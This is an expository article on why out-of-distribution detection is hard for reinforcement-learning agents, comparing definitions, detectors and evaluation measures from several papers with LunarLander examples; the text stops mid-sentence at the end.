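# Why it is hard to tell whether a reinforcement-learning agent is in or out of distribution

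## What does "out of distribution" mean for an agent that acts?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more of them. The agent trains in one environment or a limited range of them, often in a simulator. In use, it may meet a failing sensor, a heavier load or a position it never reached in training. A situation is in distribution (ID) if the training experience covered it, and out of distribution (OOD) otherwise. OOD detection means telling the two apart while the agent is running.

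The vocabulary comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and it is easiest to learn there.

### An image that belongs to no class

Suppose a company trains a classifier to name the food in a photograph, using a fixed training set and a fixed list of classes such as pizza, salad and soup. If a user uploads a selfie, the classifier will still return the name of a food, because it assigns probabilities that add up to one across the foods on its list. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain the purpose of OOD detection, which is that the program should reject the selfie.

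A network may label the selfie with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and it gave the digit it ranked highest an average probability of 91 per cent. Real digits tended to receive even higher probabilities, so the probability was misleading on its own but useful for comparing inputs. Much of the later work on detection relies on such comparisons.

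Yang and colleagues treat the data as a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$, where $X$ is the input (the photograph) and $Y$ is its label (the food). Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ and leaves the labels unchanged. Semantic shift changes $P(Y)$, typically because a new class appears, and also changes $P(X)$, since new kinds of object look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a road camera system. Night-time driving is a covariate shift because the categories are familiar but the pictures are dark. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no category for it.

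Even here the definitions differ slightly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the conditional distribution $P(Y \mid X)$, the rule that links a picture to its label, stays the same. If users start to upload more pizza and less salad, $P(Y)$ changes but that rule does not, so the case counts as covariate shift under this definition but not under Yang and colleagues' definition.

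Whether a shift should trigger an alarm depends on whether the classifier is supposed to handle it. Most developers want a food classifier to recognise pizza in bad light, so most detection research looks only for new classes. A typical test treats CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, as in distribution and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as out of distribution, and the two must not share a label. Yang and colleagues make an exception for many reinforcement-learning tasks, such as game playing, where agents are not designed to transfer to another environment. For these tasks, they argue, "distribution" should mean the distribution of inputs, and the agent should decline to act in an environment that differs from the one it trained in. This definition is hard to apply because an agent's actions partly determine its inputs.

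### A lander and its closed loop

LunarLander is a simulator in which an agent tries to land a spacecraft on a pad. Its documentation, Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, describes the craft's state with eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of rotation, and two flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent has four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. Each run starts with the craft at the top of the screen, where it gets a random push, and ends when the craft crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest. Rewards rise as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and fall as it tilts or burns fuel. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100.

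The standard model for a task of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$ and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Most versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The transition function is also called the dynamics. In LunarLander, the dynamics include gravity, which is −10 by default. With gravity at −12, the same engine burn in the same state leads to a different next state, though each of the eight numbers describing that next state may still look ordinary.

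A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a framework for testing detectors, trained a LunarLander policy for 210,000 steps, until it averaged about 230 points a run (200 counts as a solution), and then left it unchanged for all their tests. One step of such a run yields a transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$: a state, the action taken and the state that followed. The whole run is a trajectory,

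$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0,\ s_1, a_1, r_1,\ \dots,\ s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, r_{T-1},\ s_T),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps, here at most 500.

When the craft tilts, the policy fires a side engine. The burn changes the tilt, which is one of the eight numbers the policy uses to choose its next action. This is a closed loop, in which actions affect later observations and those observations affect later actions. A food classifier has no such loop, because its label for one photograph doesn't affect what the next user uploads.

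Because of this loop, anyone studying faults has to introduce them during a live run. To imitate a stuck engine, Mittag and colleagues make the simulator repeat one engine action in place of the action that the policy commands. If they edited the actions in a finished recording instead, the recorded states would no longer follow from them, since a craft with a stuck engine would have flown somewhere else and the policy would have issued different commands there. A broken engine counts as a change in the environment because, in the usual division, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out, the agent is only the learner and decision maker, and everything outside it, including the engines, belongs to the environment.

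### Occupancy

A policy does not visit all states equally often. A cautious policy may bring the lander down slowly and upright, while another lets it drop and brakes late. Both fly in the same simulator under the same transition function, but their recordings contain different speeds at different heights. Occupancy is the measure of this: how often a given policy in a given environment reaches each state and action. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, give the standard discounted form,

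$$d^{\pi}(s, a) = (1 - \gamma)\,\bigl[\,p_0(s, a) + \gamma\, p_1(s, a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s, a) + \dots\bigr].$$

For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the formula starts with $p_t(s, a)$, the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time step $t$. It multiplies this probability by $\gamma^t$, so that later visits weigh less, and adds up the results over all time steps. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $(1-\gamma)$ in front makes the total over all states and actions equal one. Occupancy is thus a probability distribution that gives each state-action pair's discounted share of visits. Some papers leave the factor out. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022), for example, defines occupancy as the expected discounted number of visits. It also defines occupancy for regions of states and actions,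 which LunarLander needs because a craft almost never returns to exactly the same position and velocity.

Discounting changes how much weight each state gets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a two-state problem about when to replace an engine. Without discounting, the best policy spends 66.7 per cent of its time in the good state. With discounting and a start in the good state, that state's share rises to 69.0 per cent because early steps count for more. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Mittag and colleagues used to train their lander, the first hundred steps carry about 63 per cent of the total weight.

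Occupancy gives "distribution" a mathematical meaning for an agent, but engineers can't observe it directly. They have only a finite set of recordings. Asadulaev and colleagues, like many others, treat each recorded pair as an independent draw from the occupancy of the policy that collected it, and they note that this is a convenience for analysis. In real recordings each step resembles the one before it, so a thousand steps from one descent cover much less than a thousand unrelated situations would.

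### What a detector does

An agent outside its training experience can fail silently, with actions that look as decisive as ever, so it is useful to have an alarm that lets something else take over. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention a handover to a human supervisor. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an autonomous car that parks itself at the side of the road. A system may also switch to a simpler controller that its designers trust. Some fallback has to exist because an agent that declines to act has in effect chosen to do nothing. A lander that does this keeps falling, whereas a classifier can reject a selfie and wait for the next picture.

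Engineers fit a detector on reference data, the recorded experience that they choose to treat as in distribution. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, these data are thirty fault-free LunarLander runs. The detector gives each step of a new run an anomaly score, which is higher for more suspicious steps. One simple detector in the benchmark measures how far the current state is from the average reference state, allowing for how much the state's eight numbers normally vary.

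Other scores are based on uncertainty, which has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data would not remove. Sedlmeier and colleagues explain the difference with cars on a highway. If someone predicts how far cars travel in a given time without recording their speed, the distances will vary in a way that more observations of the same kind cannot explain, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. If the records do include speed, but every car so far has driven at the same speed, the uncertainty about faster cars is epistemic, and observing a few fast cars would reduce it. Both kinds can occur in LunarLander. With the optional wind switched on, gusts push the craft about, but the eight state numbers do not include the wind, so predictions from those numbers alone keep some aleatoric uncertainty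 however many windy runs the engineers record. If the recordings lack steep tilts, the uncertainty about them is epistemic, and new recordings that include them could reduce it.

Epistemic uncertainty is attractive for detection because training should lower it for the states and actions the agent encountered and leave it high elsewhere. A common way to estimate it is to train several networks on the same task, often on different samples of the data, and measure how much their predictions disagree. Sedlmeier and colleagues do this with networks that predict future reward. They define any state-action pair that did not occur in training as out of distribution.

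In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) raise an alarm at any step whose score is at or above a fixed threshold. For most of the detectors they compare, they set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of steps exceed it in fault-free runs that they did not use for fitting.

We can define the usual measures of a detector's performance with a made-up run of five steps in which a fault begins at step 4.

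| Step | True condition | Anomaly score | Alarm at threshold 0.5 | Alarm at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ID | 0.1 | no | no |
| 2 | ID | 0.6 | yes | no |
| 3 | ID | 0.4 | no | no |
| 4 | OOD | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 5 | OOD | 0.9 | yes | yes |

The detection rate is the share of OOD cases that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ID cases that it flags. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags both OOD steps, a detection rate of 100 per cent, but also one ID step in three. At 0.7, it flags no ID steps but only one of the two OOD steps. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the change and the alarm. It is zero at the lower threshold and one at the higher. When a detector never reacts, *OOD-RL-Bench* records the rest of the run as the delay, which is 334 steps in its LunarLander tests.

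AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD case scores above a randomly chosen ID case. The two OOD scores and three ID scores above make six pairs. The OOD score of 0.9 is higher than all three ID scores, and the 0.5 is higher than 0.1 and 0.4 but lower than 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and the maximum is 1, for perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the digit network's confidence to tell random noise from real digits. Although the network gave the noise 91 per cent confidence, the AUROC was still 0.90, because only the order of the scores matters. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not guarantee that an alarm will come early or that a usable threshold is easy to find. Hendrycks and Gimpel add that AUROC is less suitable when one kind of case is far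 rarer than the other, as faults usually are.

### Where the classifier's picture stops working

In practice, nobody can fill in the "true condition" column of the table above. A LunarLander recording holds states, actions and rewards, but no entry that marks a step as familiar or unfamiliar. Nasvytis and colleagues observe that reinforcement-learning data have no label space $Y$, so a new class of object has no direct counterpart there.

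Researchers have replaced it with their own definitions, which conflict. Stronger gravity, a noisy sensor and a rare but harmless tilt may each count as out of distribution under one definition but not another.

Finally, the reference data depend on the agent that collected them. Retraining the policy changes which states it visits and how often, even though the simulator is the same. Once a fault has pushed the lander off its usual path, the policy's reactions also partly determine which unfamiliar states it reaches next.

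## Why does reinforcement learning have no labels for out-of-distribution situations?

A label in a classifier's training data is the class of an input, such as pizza. The developer of a detector wants a different kind of label, one that records whether a situation is ID or OOD. Neither photographs nor LunarLander recordings come with these labels, but people can add them to photographs by checking the list of classes. They mark the selfie OOD because it shows no food on the list. Reinforcement learning has no classes, so researchers have tried to derive the labels from the reward, the record of visited states, a collection of known faults, or the simulator itself.

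### What a list of classes provides

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that a decision problem has no well-defined label space. A state need not have one correct action, the way a photograph of a pizza has one correct class, because equally good policies can act differently in it. If a lander is drifting slightly left of the pad, one policy may correct at once with a side engine while another waits until the craft is lower, and both may earn the same total reward. Haider and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot simply divide inputs into ID and OOD classes, and they define OOD through changes to the MDP instead. Nasvytis and colleagues also start from the lack of a well-defined label space, and add that because of it, researchers often use "OOD detection" and "anomaly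 detection" interchangeably.

Different policies can be equally good, but even if every LunarLander state had exactly one best action, those actions would not serve as labels for out-of-distribution states. "Fire the main engine" would be the best action in many familiar states and in many that the agent has never met. Unlike a new food, which needs a new class, a new state calls for one of the same four actions.

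Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless use actions as stand-in classes. They treat a trained policy for an Atari video game as a classifier that sorts game screens by the action it chooses. For each action $c$, they collect the screens that led to it, take the network's internal description $f(s)$ of each one, and compute the mean $\hat\mu_c$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$ of those descriptions. The anomaly score of a new screen is its distance from the nearest group:

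$$M(s) = \min_c\, (f(s)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\, \hat\Sigma_c^{-1}\, (f(s)-\hat\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives a deviation less weight in directions where the group varies a lot. The resulting score is usable, but the groups lack the meaning that food classes have. A selfie is OOD for a food classifier because it fits none of the classes, whereas a strange screen is OOD here because it is far from the other screens, and that distance depends on the policy that sorted them. Two policies that play equally well but choose different actions would sort the same screens into different groups, and could give the same screen different scores.

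Even in classification, an input's class does not always determine whether it is OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) discusses a traffic-sign detector for a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the developers designed the car for. A rare European sign is inside those conditions and has a class, but it appears in only a few training images. It is therefore OOD relative to what the model learned, but ID relative to what the developers intended. The usual choice to flag only new classes and ignore bad light is also a convention.

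Still, the convention of treating unseen classes as out of distribution is convenient, and reinforcement learning has nothing like it. With a list of classes, a person can judge a case without consulting the training data. For example, anyone can see that a selfie is not soup without knowing how many photographs of soup the training set contained. Test cases are also easy to collect, since any set of pictures that shares no class with the training set will do. But a lander falling at twice its usual speed is still a lander, and the same four actions apply. To judge whether its state is familiar, someone has to look at the training experience and decide how similar a state must be to count as familiar.

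### Reward as a label

Reward can replace labels only if somebody keeps computing it after training ends. Reinforcement learning already uses reward to judge behaviour, so an engineer could then mark a run as OOD if it earns much less than the training runs did. Computing the reward is easy in a simulator, but Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that it is often infeasible in real use, for example when only a human supervisor or a costly monitoring system can judge the agent's actions. They therefore want the reward withheld in realistic test problems. They set aside the case where reward is available and only a drop in performance matters, because statistical comparison already works well there.

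Even when someone records the reward, it is a poor label for a single step. In LunarLander, the largest reward or penalty arrives when the craft lands or crashes, which may be hundreds of steps after an engine fault began. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) recorded 10,000 runs of a fixed policy in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The variance of the reward kept changing during a run, and rewards hundreds of steps apart were still correlated. So a low reward at step 50 may be normal for that step, and one stumble can accompany many low rewards in a row.

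Adding up the rewards of a whole run removes some of this trouble but leaves the problem of luck. Suppose that a lander's return, its total reward in one run, averages 200 points with a standard deviation of 50, and that a fault lowers the average by 1 per cent, or 2 points. An engineer averages $n$ runs and wants a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of catching the fault. The average of $n$ runs has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{n}$. For the false-alarm rate, the alarm line must be 1.645 of these standard deviations below 200. For the detection rate, the faulty average must be another 1.282 below the line. The 2 points must cover both gaps:

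$$2 = (1.645 + 1.282)\,\frac{50}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{2.927 \times 50}{2}\right)^2 \approx 5{,}350.$$

The engineer would need about 5,350 runs with the fault present. If each lasted the full 500 steps, that would be nearly 2.7 million steps, about thirteen times as many as Mittag and colleagues used to train their lander. Larger losses are much easier to detect, because the number of runs needed falls with the square of the loss. A loss of 20 points takes about 54 runs, and a loss of 100 points takes three. But chance also produces moderate losses. If returns roughly follow a bell curve, about one in ten sets of ten fault-free runs will average below 180.

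The figure of 5,350 runs is for a plain average, and better tests need fewer. Greenberg and Mannor give each time step its own weight, calculated from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the rewards. For example, if the lander's run has two independent halves whose rewards have standard deviations of 10 and 49, the whole run still has a standard deviation of about 50. If the fault takes one point from each half, the noise in the second half makes the loss hard to detect in a plain sum. Weighting each half by the inverse of its variance reduces the number of runs needed to about 820.

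In Greenberg and Mannor's experiments with altered simulators, their test detected drops in reward faster and more often than three alternatives, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Their proof that the test is optimal assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that the fault lowers them equally at every step. They also show, without assuming normality, that the test beats the plain average over long recordings. The test needs fault-free reference runs to estimate the covariances, and 300 runs gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

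There are good ways to detect a drop in an agent's reward, but an agent can be out of distribution and still get about as much reward as before. In Cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, Haider and colleagues introduced severe disturbances such as an outside force on the pole. The policy compensated, and its reward fell by only 2 per cent on average. Their detector, which compares each new state with the one that a learned model predicted, still separated disturbed steps from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.96. They note that an MDP could, in principle, change drastically without affecting the reward. Reward can even increase, as it tended to when Nasvytis and colleagues added noise to the states of Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing itself upwards.

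### Whether the agent has been there before

Based on Sedlmeier and colleagues' definition, one could label situations more directly by checking whether the state and action occurred in training. This works in a small grid world, where an agent can return to exactly the same square. In LunarLander, however, practically every step in the air would count as new, even when nothing is wrong with the craft.

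An engineer could divide each of the six continuous numbers in the lander's state into bins and check whether the training run reached the same combination of bins, but what counts as new would then depend largely on the number of bins the engineer chose. With ten bins per number, two leg flags and four actions, there are 16 million combinations, and a training run of 210,000 steps can reach at most 1.3 per cent of them. With five bins per number there are 250,000 combinations, and the same run could reach at most 84 per cent, although a real lander would reach far fewer because it keeps to similar paths.

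Detectors usually measure a distance instead, which requires choosing a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues pick a confidence level and flag any screen whose score $M(s)$ exceeds the matching value of a chi-squared distribution. They derive this distribution by assuming that the network's descriptions are Gaussian within each action group. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. It measures how badly a diffusion model, a type of generative network, reconstructs a sample, and places the cut-off at the 99th percentile of the errors on ID samples, which flags about 1% of those samples. A percentile is a sensible way to limit false alarms, but it does not establish that samples just above the cut-off differ in kind from those just below it.

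Measuring distance from the bulk of the data also fails to separate rare states from states that the training data doesn't cover. In some of Haider and colleagues' tasks, each run begins with a short movement from the starting position to a stable one, where the robot then stays. The agent went through this start-up phase in every training run, but it takes so few steps that its states are sparse in the recordings. Detectors that followed the density of the data scored it as more anomalous than the later steps in which the experimenters had slightly disturbed the robot. A detector that fitted a single Gaussian to the data had an AUROC of 0.27 in Cartpole and 0.23 in Pusher, a robot-arm task, both far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

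The opposite error occurred with the severe disturbances in Cartpole. The policy corrected for them so well that the cart and pole stayed in familiar states, so a detector that measured the distance to the nearest recorded states did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49. When Haider and colleagues applied the same method to whole transitions, which include the action and the next state, the AUROC rose to 0.65.

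### Examples of anomalies

Müller and colleagues argue that engineers cannot, in general, make up for the lack of a definition of OOD by training a classifier to tell normal flight from examples of anomalies, such as a stuck engine, a dead sensor or a strong gust. They point out that normal data are cheap, while anomalous data are scarce, expensive and in most cases impossible to obtain, so no collection of anomalies will be exhaustive. For example, the developers of an autonomous car can record plenty of ordinary traffic, but not every unusual event the car might encounter. Nasvytis and colleagues likewise fit their detector, DEXTER, on normal data alone because they assume that no anomalous data will be available in advance.

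OOD examples can also be too easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues took their OOD screens from other Atari games. Müller and colleagues object to such tests because the foreign images have such different objects, colours and textures that an ordinary computer-vision model could very likely spot them. A detector that passes may still miss a subtle change in the game the agent is playing.

The choice of examples matters even if engineers use them only to compare finished detectors. Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER, which looks for patterns over ten-step windows, with Haider and colleagues' detector. On five severe disturbances in Cartpole, including a heavier body and an outside force, Haider and colleagues' detector had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.0, while DEXTER had 0.55 to 0.71. In other tests, sensor noise kept the same strength but became correlated over time, as it might with a smudge on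 a camera lens. DEXTER did better in 17 of those 18 settings, and Haider and colleagues' detector averaged 0.59. Engineers with only the severe disturbances as examples would have picked a detector that does little better than guessing on correlated noise.

Mittag and colleagues warn that publishing a set of anomalies has a similar risk, because later developers can tune their detectors to it. They recommend testing detectors on families of anomalies that the developers have not seen. This is a fairer test, although someone still chooses the hidden families based on their own idea of what can go wrong.

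The lack of examples also makes it harder for engineers to set the alarm threshold. Haider and colleagues tried three simple rules for setting it from fault-free runs. They used the highest anomaly score in those runs, one and a half times that score, or the average score. They judged the results by the F1 score, which is high only if the detector catches most OOD steps and most of its alarms are correct.

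| Task | Threshold at the highest score | Threshold at 1.5 times the highest score | Threshold at the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

They attribute the reversal to HalfCheetah's longer runs, which produced more data and therefore more extreme peaks, making the highest score too lenient a limit. They could tell which rule worked best only because they had disturbed the simulators themselves and knew which steps were affected.

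### Full knowledge of the simulator

Labels can be hard to get even in a simulator, where engineers can log every training step and read the rules of motion from the program. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) tried to test for two conditions: a changed environment, and a state that the agent encountered too rarely in training. They could create a changed environment by altering gravity or disturbing the agent's actions. But rarely encountered states also occur when the simulator is unchanged, and Prashant and colleagues write that testing for them requires knowing both the training distribution and the transition function.

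Instead, they used states whose status they considered clear. "Known certain" states are those the agent visits often and whose next states are fairly predictable, while "known uncertain" states are those it rarely sees and whose next states are hard to predict. High speeds are an example of uncertain states in LunarLander and in Pendulum, a task of swinging up and balancing a rod, because the trained policy rarely reaches them. On this test in LunarLander, their detector and Sedlmeier and colleagues' uncertainty-based detector both had an AUROC of about 0.85.

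The clear cases make a test possible, but they leave out states the agent has met only a few times, which people would disagree about how to label. Rarity and unpredictability also go together in the clear cases, though they don't always. A fast pendulum obeys the same equations of motion as a slow one, so its next state may be easy to predict even if the agent has seldom seen a pendulum move that fast. A state that the trained policy avoids may still have been common during training. For example, a lander that has not yet learned to brake probably falls fast many times.

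Prashant and colleagues also set out what the true label should be when two kinds of detector disagree. One flags a step when the agent's estimate of future reward is uncertain, and the other flags a transition that would have been improbable in training.

| Estimate of future reward | Transition, judged by training | Label they treat as true |
|---|---|---|
| uncertain | improbable | OOD |
| uncertain | probable | ID |
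| confident | improbable | OOD |
| confident | probable | ID |

The paper derives the labels in the two middle rows by argument. If the transition is probable but the estimate is uncertain, the paper attributes the uncertainty to later steps and labels the present step ID. If the transition is improbable but the estimate is confident, it concludes that either the dynamics are very random there or the environment has changed without the estimate reflecting it, and it labels both cases OOD. This reasoning is plausible, but the last column matches the middle column in every row. The "ground truth" therefore restates the paper's transition-based definition and gives no independent reason to prefer it.

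Even with complete records, engineers would still have to decide which states count as covered by training. Suppose they log all 210,000 steps of a training run and find that the lander was in a certain region of states for about 21 of them, or one in every 10,000. They can also read the exact probability of every next state from the simulator. They still have to decide whether 21 visits are enough for the region to count as covered, and that depends on how much the agent could learn from similar states nearby.

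## Which changes count as out of distribution?

Only researchers who define OOD by states need to decide whether 21 visits make a region of states familiar. Others define it by changes in the environment, so they count a rarely visited state as in distribution as long as gravity, the engines and the sensors work as they did in training. The definitions also differ in how large a change must be to count, and some papers give one definition in words and use another in their formulas or experiments.

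### States the agent has not met

Sedlmeier and colleagues sort state-action pairs into two sets. A pair $(s, a)$ belongs to the in-distribution set $\mathbb{I}$ if the training data contain a transition that starts with it, whatever the next state and reward were. All other pairs form the OOD set $\mathbb{O}$. If $U$ is the agent's epistemic uncertainty about future reward, they expect that

$$U(\mathbb{O}) > U(\mathbb{I}).$$

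A single visit moves a pair from $\mathbb{O}$ to $\mathbb{I}$, but uncertainty changes more gradually. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite earlier work on regression in which uncertainty was roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. The agent may therefore be almost as uncertain about a pair it has visited once, which is ID by definition, as about a pair it has never visited.

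This definition does not depend on the next state. If gravity changes, a familiar state and action remain ID even though the same engine burn now leads to a different next state. The definition also does not cover randomness, because Sedlmeier and colleagues consider only deterministic MDPs, in which an action in a given state has only one possible outcome.

Their experiments label cases differently. In one, an agent crosses a grid of 12 by 4 squares from a random start on the left to a random goal on the right. The mildest altered version moves the range of starting columns one square to the right and the range of goal columns one to the left. Each range keeps four of its five columns, so if all positions are equally likely, 16 out of 25 runs (64 per cent) begin with a combination of columns that training also used. Training had 400 combinations of start and goal squares and lasted 10,000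 runs, so the agent almost certainly met all of them. The experiment still labels every step in the altered version OOD, so the labels depend on the version of the environment, not on the state-action pair.

### Changed dynamics, minor and severe

Danesh and Fern, in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), studied how states follow one another. Nasvytis and colleagues quote their definition of the task, which is to detect when "the dynamics of a temporal process change" compared with training. The task covers "sensor-injected" anomalies, which corrupt the agent's observations, and "dynamics-injected" anomalies, which alter physical parameters of the simulator.

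Calling a sensor fault a change in dynamics makes sense if the "temporal process" is the sequence of readings that the agent receives, because noise changes how one reading follows another even when the lander flies as before. Müller and colleagues list four anomalies that Danesh and Fern proposed, all of which change the readings but not the physics: random noise, features set to zero, features multiplied by a constant, and noise that grows over time.

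Haider and colleagues consider this too narrow and instead define OOD by changes to the environment's dynamics. They call the training MDP $\mathcal{M}_A$ and write $\Gamma$ for a semantic perturbation, a change that turns one MDP into another. Samples from $\mathcal{M}_A$ are ID and samples from $\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_A)$ are OOD. The perturbation may affect any aspect of the MDP, but it should shift the transition function to count as semantic. They exclude sensor noise because it hides part of the state from the agent without altering the dynamics, and because classical methods for detecting it already work in most reinforcement-learning systems.

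This definition also seems to exclude one of Sedlmeier and colleagues' own test cases. They trained a LunarLander agent with the landing pad in the upper left of the screen, then moved the pad towards the lower right. Because they had added the pad's position to the state, the same action in the same state still has the same result, so the transition function is unchanged.

Haider and colleagues then ask how strong a perturbation must be before a detector should notice it, and they describe two extremes:

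- If the perturbation is minor, $\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_A) \approx \mathcal{M}_A$, they expect any policy to perform as if nothing had happened, and they do not expect an alarm.
- If it is severe, $\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_A) \neq \mathcal{M}_A$, they expect the policy to suffer and the detector to raise an alarm.

They admit this may oversimplify some cases. The symbols do not mark a boundary, because an MDP with gravity at −10.001 is both approximately equal to the original and different from it. The expectation about the policy can also fail, because a policy that compensates well for a large physical change may lose almost no reward.

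Other researchers do not exempt minor changes. Prashant and colleagues created altered LunarLander environments by setting gravity to random values between −0.1 and −12, where the training value was −10. If they drew these values uniformly, about one in twelve fell within 0.5 of the training value. They counted all of these environments as changed, though Haider and colleagues might have called some of the changes minor.

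Defining OOD by the environment a sample came from also means that two identical samples can have different labels. Suppose a stuck engine repeats a main-engine burn just when the policy commands one. The step is OOD because it comes from a perturbed MDP, but no detector could recognise this from the step alone, since it is exactly what it would have been without the fault.

### Unfamiliar contexts

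Müller and colleagues use a model called the block contextual MDP, in which a context $c$ determines both the state space and the transition function:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = \{T^c, S^c\}.$$

For a car, the context might include the weather and the condition of the brakes. It may change in the middle of a run, so the model can represent brakes that gradually lose power. Müller and colleagues divide all contexts into a normal set and an anomalous set that do not overlap, and look for a density $p$ such that

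$$p(c) > p(c') \quad \text{for every normal } c \text{ and every anomalous } c'.$$

The agent does not observe the context directly, and engineers have data from only some normal contexts. Suppose a car's developers regard fog as normal but never recorded any. Müller and colleagues summarize the task as deciding whether the agent is in a familiar or an unfamiliar context. Fog should trigger an alarm under that description because it is unfamiliar, but not under the inequality, because the developers count fog as normal.

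The inequality also assumes that contexts have already been divided into normal and anomalous. Müller and colleagues ask what a "small change" is and which changes a detector can safely ignore, but leave both questions open. They suggest relying on domain knowledge, as engineers do when they specify the weather and traffic in which an autonomous car must be safe.

A context can include things that do not affect the agent's task. In one of their examples, an autonomous car on a highway passes the first signs of a forest fire. A car trained to ignore scenery would drive on, but they want a detector to report the fire to the operator. Under Haider and colleagues' definition, the fire would not yet justify an alarm, since the car still steers and brakes as usual.

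### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Nasvytis and colleagues adapted their terms from Yang and colleagues' survey of classifiers. A sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations but not the dynamics. It may turn the task into a partially observable MDP, in which observations no longer reveal the full state. A semantic anomaly changes the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Generalised OOD detection means detecting either kind. *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on a newer detector, adopts all three terms.

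Sensory and semantic anomalies can be similar. Nasvytis and colleagues use the same kind of random noise to create one of each in two test environments. In the first, they add the noise to what the agent sees after the simulator computes the next state, which is a sensory anomaly. In the second, they add it to the state before the simulator computes the next one, which is a semantic anomaly. A single error in a reading is gone at the next step, whereas a change to the state carries over into later states. But if the noise is correlated over time, errors in the readings also persist, and it becomes harder to tell from a recording which kind of anomaly occurred.

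Nasvytis and colleagues object that Haider and colleagues' definition has no term for anomalies in the observations, which much of the earlier work had studied. They also point out that anomalies in the observations and in the dynamics can occur together. For example, a car trained in normal conditions might drive into a heavy hailstorm, where ice blurs the camera images and makes the road slippery. They want terms that distinguish the two effects, and they think a good detector should notice both. Danesh and Fern's terms, "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected", do distinguish them, but Nasvytis and colleagues object that these terms do not match the vocabulary used outside reinforcement learning.

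These objections are largely about vocabulary. Haider and colleagues' definition classifies the hailstorm as OOD because of the ice, but it has no way to record that the camera is affected too. The objection is stronger when only the camera is affected, since a car with a badly blurred camera may need to stop even though the road is dry.

Sensory and semantic anomalies also match the vocabulary for classifiers less closely than Nasvytis and colleagues suggest. If we treat the state and action as the input $X$ and the next state as the output $Y$, a change in gravity alters $P(Y \mid X)$, the rule that links them, whereas Yang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses covariate shift to mean new inputs under the same rule, which here would be a lander entering unusual states under ordinary gravity. This is neither a sensory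 nor a semantic anomaly, since nothing has disturbed the sensors or the physics. Yet Nasvytis and colleagues introduce OOD detection as identifying situations that the agent did not encounter in training, which would seem to include these states.

### States and environments together

Prashant and colleagues include both unfamiliar states and changed environments. They argue that detectors based on uncertainty about future reward miss disturbances to the environment, while detectors based on transitions miss unfamiliar states. They therefore distinguish two types:

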